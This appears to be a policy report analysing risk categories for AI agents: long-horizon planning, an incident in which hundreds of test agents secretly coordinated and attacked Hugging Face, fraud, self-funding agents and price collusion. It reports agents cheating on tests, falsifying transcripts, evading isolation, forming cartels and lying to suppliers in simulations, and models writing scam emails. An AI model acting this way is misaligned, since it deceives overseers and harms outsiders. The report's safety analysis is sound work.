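Constantin says OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework because of Astra's cyber abilities and the break-in at Hugging Face, neither of which has much to do with persuading the public. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September, it still applied the framework introduced in April 2025. Persuasion is no longer one of OpenAI's categories, although some press reports from 2026 still list it.

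Under version 2, OpenAI commits to publishing its evaluations for each Tracked Category when it releases a major model. Persuasion is no longer a Tracked Category, so OpenAI can leave it out of a model's safety report without breaking any commitment in the framework. OpenAI may still test for persuasion, but outsiders can't rely on seeing a comparable result for every new model, which they would need to tell whether models' persuasive ability is levelling off.

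## Long-horizon planning and coordinated action by agents

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework but kept a form of long-horizon planning under study as a Research Category. Long-horizon strategic planning is the ability to choose actions now to achieve a result weeks or months away, and to change the plan when people react or something goes wrong. It matters to safety because many severe harms take a long series of steps, and a model that loses track after ten of them can do little damage unaided.

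### What counts as planning

Suppose a catering company asks an AI agent to help it win the contract for a city's school meals within a year. The agent recommends bidding for one small school first to build a track record, sets money aside for a second kitchen, and predicts that a rival will cut its prices. When the rival does so in March, the agent changes the bid.

This is strategic planning, but it need not involve much autonomy, which means acting without a person directing the steps. If the company's staff approve and carry out every step, the agent has almost no autonomy, but its plan is just as good. The agent also does not need goals of its own, since it is working towards a contract the company wants. A criminal could use a planner like this, while a model with dangerous goals would be fairly harmless if it could not plan.

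A long task may not require planning. Converting 10,000 recipes to a new format might take a person months, but each recipe is independent of the others. METR makes this distinction in its tests of AI agents, counting 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

### An ability with no harm of its own

Planning is an enabling capability, so it has no natural place on a list arranged by type of harm. The ability an agent uses to win a catering contract could also help someone organise a cyberattack or a fraud. Planning could go under every heading on the list, but it would need its own heading only if it caused some separate harm.

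The usual safeguards also don't suit long-horizon planning well. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens without inconveniencing most customers, but removing its ability to plan would remove much of what customers pay for. The individual steps of a harmful plan may also look ordinary. Safeguards therefore have to focus on what an agent does and which systems it can reach.

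Long-range Autonomy has no specific harm of its own, so OpenAI defines it using harms from its other categories. A model's undirected sequence of actions counts only if it is "sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack. An agent that could run a catering company for a year but could not realize such a threat model would not meet this definition.

OpenAI says it has not set a threshold for Long-range Autonomy because the threat models are immature. It also warns, in its cybersecurity entry, that a model with both hacking skill and Long-range Autonomy might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, which could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

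The main consequence OpenAI attaches to the category is a safeguards report on misalignment, but this applies only to models that are already High or Critical in a Tracked Category. It applies to Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical in cybersecurity, but would not apply to a model that could plan for months if it were below High in every tracked domain.

OpenAI may argue in such a report that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. As models get better at long tasks, that argument no longer holds, and the company has to rely on the model's good behaviour, oversight, or limits on the model's access. OpenAI promises to decide later how Long-range Autonomy should affect its releases. It lists a more definite response for autonomous replication, which is to make it a Tracked Category.

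### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the best-known measurements of how well models handle long tasks. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It uses human time to measure a task's difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time.

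*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time-horizon estimates rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate had a wide confidence interval, 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

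*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) updates METR's measurements with new tests that include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

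Agents do much worse on real work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's own figures for research tasks its staff delegate to agents. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably about three hours or less, under a tenth of a working week. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

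In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He also argues that the forecasts are further off every month, because the length of real tasks that agents could reliably complete at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than they predicted.

Part of the explanation is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. The catering company, by contrast, faces a rival, has a limited budget and cannot withdraw a bid. METR's horizon is therefore better evidence that an agent can persist with a difficult task than that it can plan strategically.

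METR's November update included some tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Cheating makes the results harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as finding hidden answers instead of solving the task. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. Cheating counts as failure when measuring software skill, but the ability to reach a goal in ways the task's designers did not intend is also part of what makes a capable planner dangerous.

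Simulated businesses and strategy games come closer to testing strategy. Vending-Bench tests whether a model's decisions remain coherent while it runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. Games such as Diplomacy add rivals who negotiate, form alliances and break them. But these tests have rules and a final score, and a poor score does not show whether the model chose a bad plan or lost track of a good one. Nobody has established what score would correspond to a severe harm.

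### Errors over many steps

Even small error rates add up over a long plan. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step plan right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the plan. Its chance of success is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%.

Recovering from errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If the agent still makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs half of these errors, only 0.5% of steps ruin the plan, and its chance of success rises to 61%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance rises to 90%.

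| Errors the agent repairs | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| Half | 61% | 138 |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 693 |

An agent can therefore complete tasks ten times as long without getting better at the individual steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time-horizon measure, likewise attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and to models' ability to adapt to their mistakes.

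Some errors can't be repaired, because they alert a victim or spend money the agent can't get back. Suppose errors can't be repaired on ten of the 100 steps, and the agent gets each of those ten right 95% of the time. Even if it repairs nine in ten of its errors on the other 90 steps, its chance of success falls from 90% to 55%. Because very few of METR's tasks punish mistakes, they could make an agent look more dangerous than it would be in a real attack.

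An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 37% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 90%. But an agent's failures are often not independent. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not help with the tasks it always fails.

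### The Hugging Face incident

These calculations all concern a single agent, but hundreds of agents carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

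On July 8, OpenAI began a test of hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, running on several models. It intended each agent to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

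The agents divided the work. One acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all assignments. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming jobs and for vetoing or stopping actions. Some risked spoiling their own results by running experiments to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

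These counts are approximate. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion that hundreds of agents worked together.

In September, OpenAI disclosed another case of unsanctioned communication, in which models in separate training runs exchanged requests while looking for missing files, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). The models never recovered the files.

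When agents coordinate, one can repair another's error or continue after another has stopped. At Hugging Face, the coordinator took over from the agent that had set up the message board. A group can therefore pursue a plan longer than any member's time horizon. METR's main tests could not have detected this ability, since none of their tasks involved other agents. OpenAI's definition of Long-range Autonomy describes what "a model" can do and does not mention groups.

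But the incident is weaker evidence about strategic planning. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. They coordinated on a large scale for less than a week, which doesn't show that they could pursue a secret goal for months.

A High threshold for coordination might not have prevented the attack either, because it would mainly have restricted deployment, and these agents were in an internal test. To prevent a similar incident, a rule on coordination would have to apply before developers test many agents together. OpenAI has since concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

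### The proposal to prohibit long-term planning agents

Two years before the incident, five researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed much stricter treatment. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt et al., 2024), they argue that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They also propose mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build such an agent.

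Cohen and colleagues' argument does not depend on any particular harm. An agent that pursues a goal over a long period will usually achieve more of it if nobody can interrupt the agent or change its goal. It therefore has an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, even if the goal is harmless. Testing may not reveal this. A capable agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, while a test that gives it a real chance to escape control is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governance has to account for systems that nobody can test safely.

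The Hugging Face incident supports the argument in one respect, because a test harmed an outside company. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, which is worrying for anyone who relies on such records. But the researchers could still work out much of what the agents had done and why. Testing can evidently reveal dangerous behaviour in agents at this level, though more capable agents might hide it better.

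A practical objection to a ban is that ordinary products can already plan to some extent. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. A ban would have to distinguish a prohibited agent from a very good assistant, so its scope would depend almost entirely on the meaning of "sufficiently capable". Current measurements are too uncertain to draw that line precisely.

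*Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes that regulators look at the sequences of actions an agent takes autonomously instead of the computing power behind it. Regulators could observe these sequences more directly than a tendency to deceive, and a developer could comply by requiring human approval at intervals. But the rule might miss a group of agents that each take only a few steps, and it would miss an agent that plans an attack and leaves people to carry it out.

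Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents* instead recommends making agents' behaviour visible before deciding how to restrict it, and describes a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues to give agents identifiers. Kolt also co-wrote the proposed ban, and the two policies are compatible. Identifiers could help a company such as Hugging Face find out whose agents were attacking it, but they would do little against an operator who removed them.

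A ban seems premature for agents that fail at more than half of real tasks lasting a few hours. A ban would be much easier to defend if agents kept getting better at planning while developers got no better at monitoring them.

### Planning against the five tests

Whether Long-range Autonomy meets OpenAI's five tests depends mostly on the harm it enables. It is plausible and severe when an agent uses it in a cyberattack, because OpenAI already has a threat model for severe harm from cyberattacks. It is net new in scale and cost, since in 2021 nobody could assemble hundreds of skilled hackers within days for the price of computing power. Whether the harm is instantaneous or irremediable depends on what the agent is planning.

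Long-horizon planning and coordination do worst on measurability. Time horizons are becoming a better measure of persistence, but they don't closely track the potential for severe harm, and tests of strategy and coordination are even less developed. OpenAI therefore has a reasonable case for not setting a precise threshold yet. The lack of a specific harm is a weaker reason, because OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement even though it also finds the severe consequences of self-improvement hard to predict.

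### A threshold, a multiplier or a trigger

If developers gave planning its own threshold, they would have to test for it and publish the results. They would also have to choose a level. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends from well below 24 hours to far above it, so it would not have shown whether the model had crossed a 24-hour threshold. Because planning is useful for almost everything, wrongly placing a model above the threshold could keep a harmless product off the market.

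Frameworks could also treat planning as a multiplier on other capabilities, so that a model that plans well reaches the existing thresholds sooner. For example, suppose two models with the same hacking skill attempt a 100-step cyberattack. Each has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and any unrepaired error ends the attack. A model that never repairs its errors succeeds 37% of the time, while one that repairs nine in ten succeeds 90% of the time.

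OpenAI's cyber thresholds already reflect some of this difference, since they refer to complete operations and to work without human intervention. Adding a separate multiplier there could count the same ability twice. The multiplier would be more useful where developers test knowledge and planning separately, but it would not address harms that have no threshold.

The third option is a general trigger. Once a model could plan or coordinate above a certain level, the developer would have to monitor its actions, restrict its access and report on the risk of misalignment, regardless of its scores in other domains. This would cover a model that can plan for months but scores below High in every tracked domain.

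A general trigger seems the best of the three for now. The safeguards against an agent that exceeds its instructions are much the same whether it might attack a company or copy itself, so the developer needn't predict the harm. Precise measurement also matters less, because a false alarm only leads to extra monitoring, and a developer could act on the upper end of the confidence interval. One objection is that every leading model might soon exceed the threshold. The trigger would then become a standing rule for capable agents, which is close to OpenAI's existing practice of monitoring all internal use of its models with tools.

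Such a rule would work less well against misuse. If a customer tells an agent to commit fraud, the agent is following instructions when it does so, and a monitor that detects only disobedience will not flag it.

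## Fraud and independent money-making by AI agents

An AI agent that handles money can be dangerous even when no customer orders a fraud. It can cheat people on behalf of an honest customer, or make money with nobody supervising it.

Suppose an agent runs an online shop that sells second-hand bicycles. If the owner tells it to advertise bicycles that don't exist, the owner is using AI to commit fraud. If the owner wants an honest business but the agent lies to buyers about the age of the frames, the agent is committing fraud in pursuit of a permitted goal. If the owner loses interest but the agent continues trading, keeps the profits in an account it controls and pays its own computing bills, it is making money independently, even if every buyer gets a good bicycle.

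### Why an agent's own income matters

An AI agent that makes its own money can be dangerous even without committing fraud, because it can buy computing power and human help. It needs computing power to keep running and to run copies of itself, and it needs people to do what software can't, such as signing a lease or carrying boxes. Agents already pay for such help. Andon Labs, an AI safety company that puts agents in charge of real vending machines, restocks the machines for a fee when an agent asks, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

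Small differences in income can matter a great deal if an agent can copy itself. Suppose it spends $50 a day on computing, and setting up a copy costs $1,500. If it earns $45 a day, it uses up its savings and stops. At $60 a day, it can afford a copy after 150 days. At $100 a day, it can afford one after 30 days, and if every copy did equally well, there would be 1,024 agents after 300 days.

Real growth would be slower, because the copies would compete for customers and banks would close some of their accounts. The sums are also modest, since 1,024 agents that each clear $50 a day together make about $51,000 a day. The concern for a safety team is that an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs keeps running after its owner stops paying.

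### AI-written scams

The best-studied form of AI-assisted fraud is phishing, in which a message that seems to come from a trustworthy sender gets the recipient to click a link or give something away. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared phishing emails by human experts with ones that an AI system produced alone. Both had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for a control group of emails. The rate was 56% when a person could correct the AI's work. Since the AI did about as well as the experts, its main attraction for a criminal would be its much lower cost.

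Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked a link. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 18%.

The study had no emails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made the scams more effective. The link led to a page explaining the study, so the clicks don't show how many people would have lost money. On the other hand, the volunteers knew they were taking part in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

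The same researchers tested whether six leading models would write scam messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with one or more kinds of request. This matters for safety frameworks because a criminal refused by one company's model can turn to another's.

Heiding and Lermen worry most about conversations that build trust over days or weeks, which neither experiment tested. The most expensive scams work this way. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, victims reported losing $7.2 billion to fake cryptocurrency investments in 2025, more than to any other kind of fraud. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run many of these schemes, using trafficked people as forced labour. Reuters journalists who worked with Heiding and Lermen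 documented cases in which such groups made their captives use language models to deceive targets, so AI is evidently already assisting these workers, though it has not yet replaced them.

### What victims report losing

The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Of these complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million of the losses.

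| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All crimes reported | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

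In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or a supplier and asks for a payment. The romance figures include over $5 million in losses that victims attributed to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble.

People over 60 filed 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI, but they suffered 39% of the losses. Their average loss was about $112,000, compared with $40,000 for all ages.

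The 4.3% figure is probably too low, because victims often can't tell who or what wrote a message. The FBI thinks the gap between AI-related and total investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But the gap doesn't show how many cases victims missed, because it would be just as large if most investment fraud used no AI. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, points out that fraud in general also goes unreported very often.

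The count of AI-related losses also has an upward bias, because it includes the whole loss even when a criminal only used a chatbot to improve his English and might have stolen the same money without it. The FBI's comparison with 2023 and 2024 has no AI figures for either year, so it is too early to see a trend.

Developers publish reports on the misuse they catch. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI reports having disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, and that Anthropic describes similar work. These efforts show that investigators can find some of the people who misuse a model. But the networks were not necessarily all fraudulent, and their number is weak evidence of how much money they took or how many others escaped notice.

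### Agents that cheat to make a profit

Most of the evidence on agents that cheat for an honest owner comes from simulations. Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, now tests both business ethics and coherence. In Arena, its competitive version, several models run rival vending machines.

By May 2026, three of Anthropic's models had formed price cartels, falsely claimed to have paid refunds, and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Their successor, Claude Opus 4.8, still fixed prices, but less often. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no other deception or power-seeking by the model.

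The improvement didn't last. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described how Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had offered a lower price. In other simulated businesses, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference that large would still appear about one time in ten. But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easy to detect, and cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

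Claude Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench record, with an average final balance of $11,182 after a simulated year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rival agents. Over six Vending-Bench Arena runs, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

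That last result is encouraging because it suggests that agents don't need to cheat to succeed, so an owner who wants a profitable agent may not have to choose a dishonest one. Similarly, Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to fix prices.

These simulations may exaggerate how much agents would cheat in real businesses. Models often recognised that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. The instructions in the Arena test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview also put pressure on agents by threatening to shut down those that underperformed, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*. In the test of Opus 5, agents could report problems to management but got only an automatic reply, and nobody intervened.

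Real businesses also put pressure on agents, especially when they lose money. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small companies run by AI agents, and many of the companies went bankrupt. Agents under financial pressure could switch tools to recover their losses, and the options they took were often harmful, including activity on the dark web. The researchers repeated their experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models. Because the researchers had made harmful options available, the results show what agents may do when given an opportunity, but are weaker evidence that agents would look for one.

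For an honest owner, the obvious remedy is to give an agent limits along with its profit target. TechRepublic cites a separate benchmark in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. It also recommends that a person approve decisions that affect outsiders, such as refund denials and claims to suppliers, when they exceed a set level of risk or value. These measures are a small burden compared with halting a release, and they suit a danger that consists of many small deceptions.

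### Whether agents can support themselves

Agents have had mixed results with real money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic thought the model came close to succeeding but failed in some curious ways.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and others. Together they had made more than $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 per machine, before subtracting costs. Some of those sales may reflect the interest that customers who work in AI take in the machines.

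In 2026, Andon Labs tried larger businesses. It signed a lease on a café in Stockholm and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported that business was booming after two weeks, though novelty alone may have attracted customers. An AI-run shop in San Francisco had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

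Agents also have trouble keeping the money they make. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated one vending agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. In simulation, Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". An agent this easy to cheat would probably not last long without an owner to cover its losses.

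None of these agents was fully independent. A company supplied the money, the accounts and the legal identity, and could shut the business down. The projects help show whether agents can run a business, but they don't test whether an agent could keep operating against its owner's wishes.

### What the existing lists cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to covering independent money-making in its Research Category for autonomous replication and adaptation. This category covers a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its own operations, and commit illegal activities that together cause severe harm. It applies whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative.

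OpenAI joins these abilities with "and", so an agent seems to need all of them to qualify. Read literally, the definition excludes an agent that stole billions without copying itself, and one that became rich and hard to shut down without breaking any laws. It also excludes harm that uses capabilities from a Tracked Category. For example, theft that exploits a flaw in a bank's software belongs under cybersecurity, which has thresholds. Those thresholds may not apply if the agent instead persuades the bank's customers to transfer the money themselves, since there may be no software flaw involved.

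California law addresses such a case more directly. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the act that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is meant to satisfy, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. In either case, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

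- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Theft under the statute includes "theft by false pretense", which means obtaining property by lying. An agent that took payment on its own for bicycles that did not exist would therefore meet the definition if the losses were large enough. The test is whether the conduct would be a crime if a human did it, so applying it does not require deciding whether software can be a criminal.

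The oversight condition excludes much AI-assisted fraud. A criminal who reads and approves each message is supervising the conduct, so the condition isn't met, but it probably is met if he tells an agent to make money and then ignores it for a month. An agent that cheats on behalf of an honest owner could also meet the condition or not, depending on how closely the owner watches it. Price-fixing is not among the crimes listed, so the cartels in Vending-Bench would probably not count, however much they cost consumers.

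### How many victims it would take

The FBI's figures for average loss per complaint can be used to estimate how large a fraud would have to be to reach OpenAI's "hundreds of billions of dollars". The table uses $200 billion, the lowest amount that fits that phrase. The averages include some complaints with no financial loss.

| Average loss | Victims needed for SB 53's $1 billion | Victims needed for OpenAI's $200 billion |
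|---|---|---|
| $20,699 (all complaints) | 48,000 | 9.7 million |
| $40,000 (complaints that mention AI) | 25,000 | 5.0 million |
| $112,000 (the same, victims over 60) | 8,900 | 1.8 million |

An agent would have to reach many more people than it defrauded. If 11% of recipients click, as in the study of older volunteers, and one in 20 of those who click loses $40,000, the agent would have to contact about 4.5 million people to take $1 billion and about 910 million to take $200 billion. An ordinary email campaign can reach 4.5 million people, but 910 million is close to three times the population of the United States, and banks and the police would presumably notice long before the agent had contacted that many.

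SB 53's threshold looks far easier to reach, but much depends on what counts as a "single incident", which the definition leaves unclear. If one agent's campaign against 25,000 people is a single incident, an automated version of today's scams could qualify. If each victim is a separate incident, the agent would have to take more than $1 billion from one victim, and only a government, a bank or a very large company has that much to lose. All the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 add up to less than $1 billion.

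OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no time limit, so losses might build up to $200 billion over several years. If AI-related losses doubled every year from their 2025 level, the running total would pass that figure in the eighth year. If they grew by 26% a year, as all reported losses did in 2025, it would take 18 years. But these losses would come from thefts by many unconnected criminals, and OpenAI probably would not treat them as one threat model.

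### Fraud against the five tests

AI-assisted fraud is plausible, since it already happens. It is also net new in cost, because in 2021 a criminal who wanted to hold thousands of convincing conversations had to hire or coerce people. It falls short on severity, as the table shows. Click rates are also only a rough proxy for money lost. Nor does it clearly pass the last test. Each victim's loss is immediate, but total losses build up gradually, so banks and investigators have time to step in. OpenAI therefore has a good case for setting no threshold for it.

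The same reasoning applies to agents that cheat on behalf of an honest owner, but a popular agent could repeat the same deception in thousands of businesses without any single owner seeing the pattern. The developer could more easily find it by testing the model before release and looking for similar complaints afterwards.

Independent money-making is not severe on its own, because running a profitable shop harms nobody. The danger comes from what the agent buys, much as the danger of long-horizon planning comes from what it enables. If an agent had spread its money and copies across many countries, there might be no feasible way to stop it, so this danger is more plausibly irremediable than fraud.

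An agent's ability to support itself would also be fairly easy to measure. A tester could give an agent a starting sum, charge it the market price for its computing and any human help, and see whether it had more or less money after six months. The projects in San Francisco and Stockholm are crude versions of this test. Repeated losses would be good evidence that the agent could not yet support itself, though a steady profit wouldn't prove that it could resist shutdown. OpenAI says it may make autonomous replication a Tracked Category, and a steady profit in such a test would be a sensible reason to do so.

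### Banks, identity checks and criminal law

Many people would reply that fraud is an old crime with its own defences, and that AI developers are the wrong people to fight it. One of the volunteers who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told Heiding and Lermen that his bank had recently saved him from losing money in a real scam by declining the transaction. The bank didn't need to know whether a person or a machine had written to him. Its check would also have worked against a scammer using a model with no safeguards, whereas no developer's framework can guarantee protection in that case.

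Heiding and Lermen point out that a fraudulent message and an honest one can be identical, so a filter often can't tell them apart from the text. They recommend digital identity systems that let people verify a sender, and identity checks for anyone who registers a domain. They also want governments to require AI companies to monitor for misuse. Governments should, in their view, consider making these companies liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. Liability would give developers a reason to act without anyone having to set a capability threshold.

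The defences have gaps. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, where there may be no bank to refuse a payment. The FBI's Operation Level Up, which counters cryptocurrency investment scams, has prevented more than $500 million in potential losses since 2024, but victims lost over 14 times that amount to such scams in 2025 alone.

For ordinary fraud, this is mainly an argument for better payment checks. The reply is harder to apply to an agent with nobody behind it, because police can arrest a fraudster or fine a careless owner but can't threaten software with prison. Identity checks should stop an agent from opening a bank account in its own name, and that may be the strongest barrier to its independence at present. But an agent with money could pay someone to open the account, and that person might not know or ask who the employer was.

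## Market manipulation and price collusion by AI agents

The agents that formed cartels in Vending-Bench could message one another. In other experiments, pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without communicating, although nobody asked them to. Anyone who tries to stop this may find no evidence of secret communication or of human intent to cause harm.

### Manipulation, collusion and herding

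Market manipulation means distorting a price or misleading other traders about supply and demand. In one form, spoofing, a trader who wants to sell shares places large orders to buy them, waits for other people to push the price up, sells, and cancels the orders. American law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel an order before anyone accepts it.

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the level that competition would produce. They may agree to do this explicitly, or they may collude tacitly, without an agreement, when each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) notes that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements.

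Herding happens when many traders buy or sell the same thing at once, perhaps because they reason alike. It requires no intent and is not in itself illegal, but it can do a lot of damage.

Market manipulation is harder to prosecute when a program learns it by itself. Suppose a fund tells a trading agent to make money, and the agent finds by trial and error that it earns more when it places large orders and cancels them a second later. Other traders lose as much as they would to a human spoofer, but the fund's managers never decided to mislead anyone and may not know about the orders, so a prosecutor who has to prove intent may have nobody to charge.

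Collusion leaves a similar gap. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, argue that collusion between learning programs falls outside existing antitrust enforcement, which looks for communication or evidence of shared intent. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, describe how honest merchants could collude without meaning to. A cautious merchant asks a chatbot whether it will lead her to collude with other sellers, and it says it won't, as GPT-4 did when the researchers asked. If her competitors do the same and they all let the chatbot set their prices, the prices may still rise together.

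American officials have suggested that companies can't just blame the software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This gives companies a reason to find out how their pricing tools work, but a price that nobody agreed on still doesn't count as an agreement.

### How programs learn to keep prices high

Suppose two ferry companies serve the same route, and a program sets each company's fare every morning. Each company makes $20,000 a day if both charge the high fare and $10,000 if both charge the low fare. If only one charges the low fare, it makes $28,000 and its rival makes $4,000. On any single day, each company therefore makes more by charging the low fare, whatever the other charges.

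Each program keeps a table that estimates how much every fare is worth in the long run, given the fares that both companies charged the day before. At first the programs experiment by choosing fares at random. Undercutting gets a high estimate at this stage, because a rival that chooses at random doesn't retaliate. Over time, the programs experiment less and rely more on their tables. Once each has learned to respond to a fare cut with its own, which earns it $10,000 instead of $4,000, undercutting starts a price war.

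After each day, the program updates one entry in its table:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (today's profit + *δ* × best estimate for tomorrow)

Here *α* is the learning rate, which determines how much one day's experience counts, and *δ* is the value of a dollar tomorrow compared with a dollar today. Suppose *α* is 0.15 and *δ* is 0.95. High fares every day are then worth $20,000 ÷ 0.05, or $400,000. Undercutting earns an extra $8,000 on the first day, but if it leads to two days of low fares before both companies return to high ones, it is worth only about $389,000.

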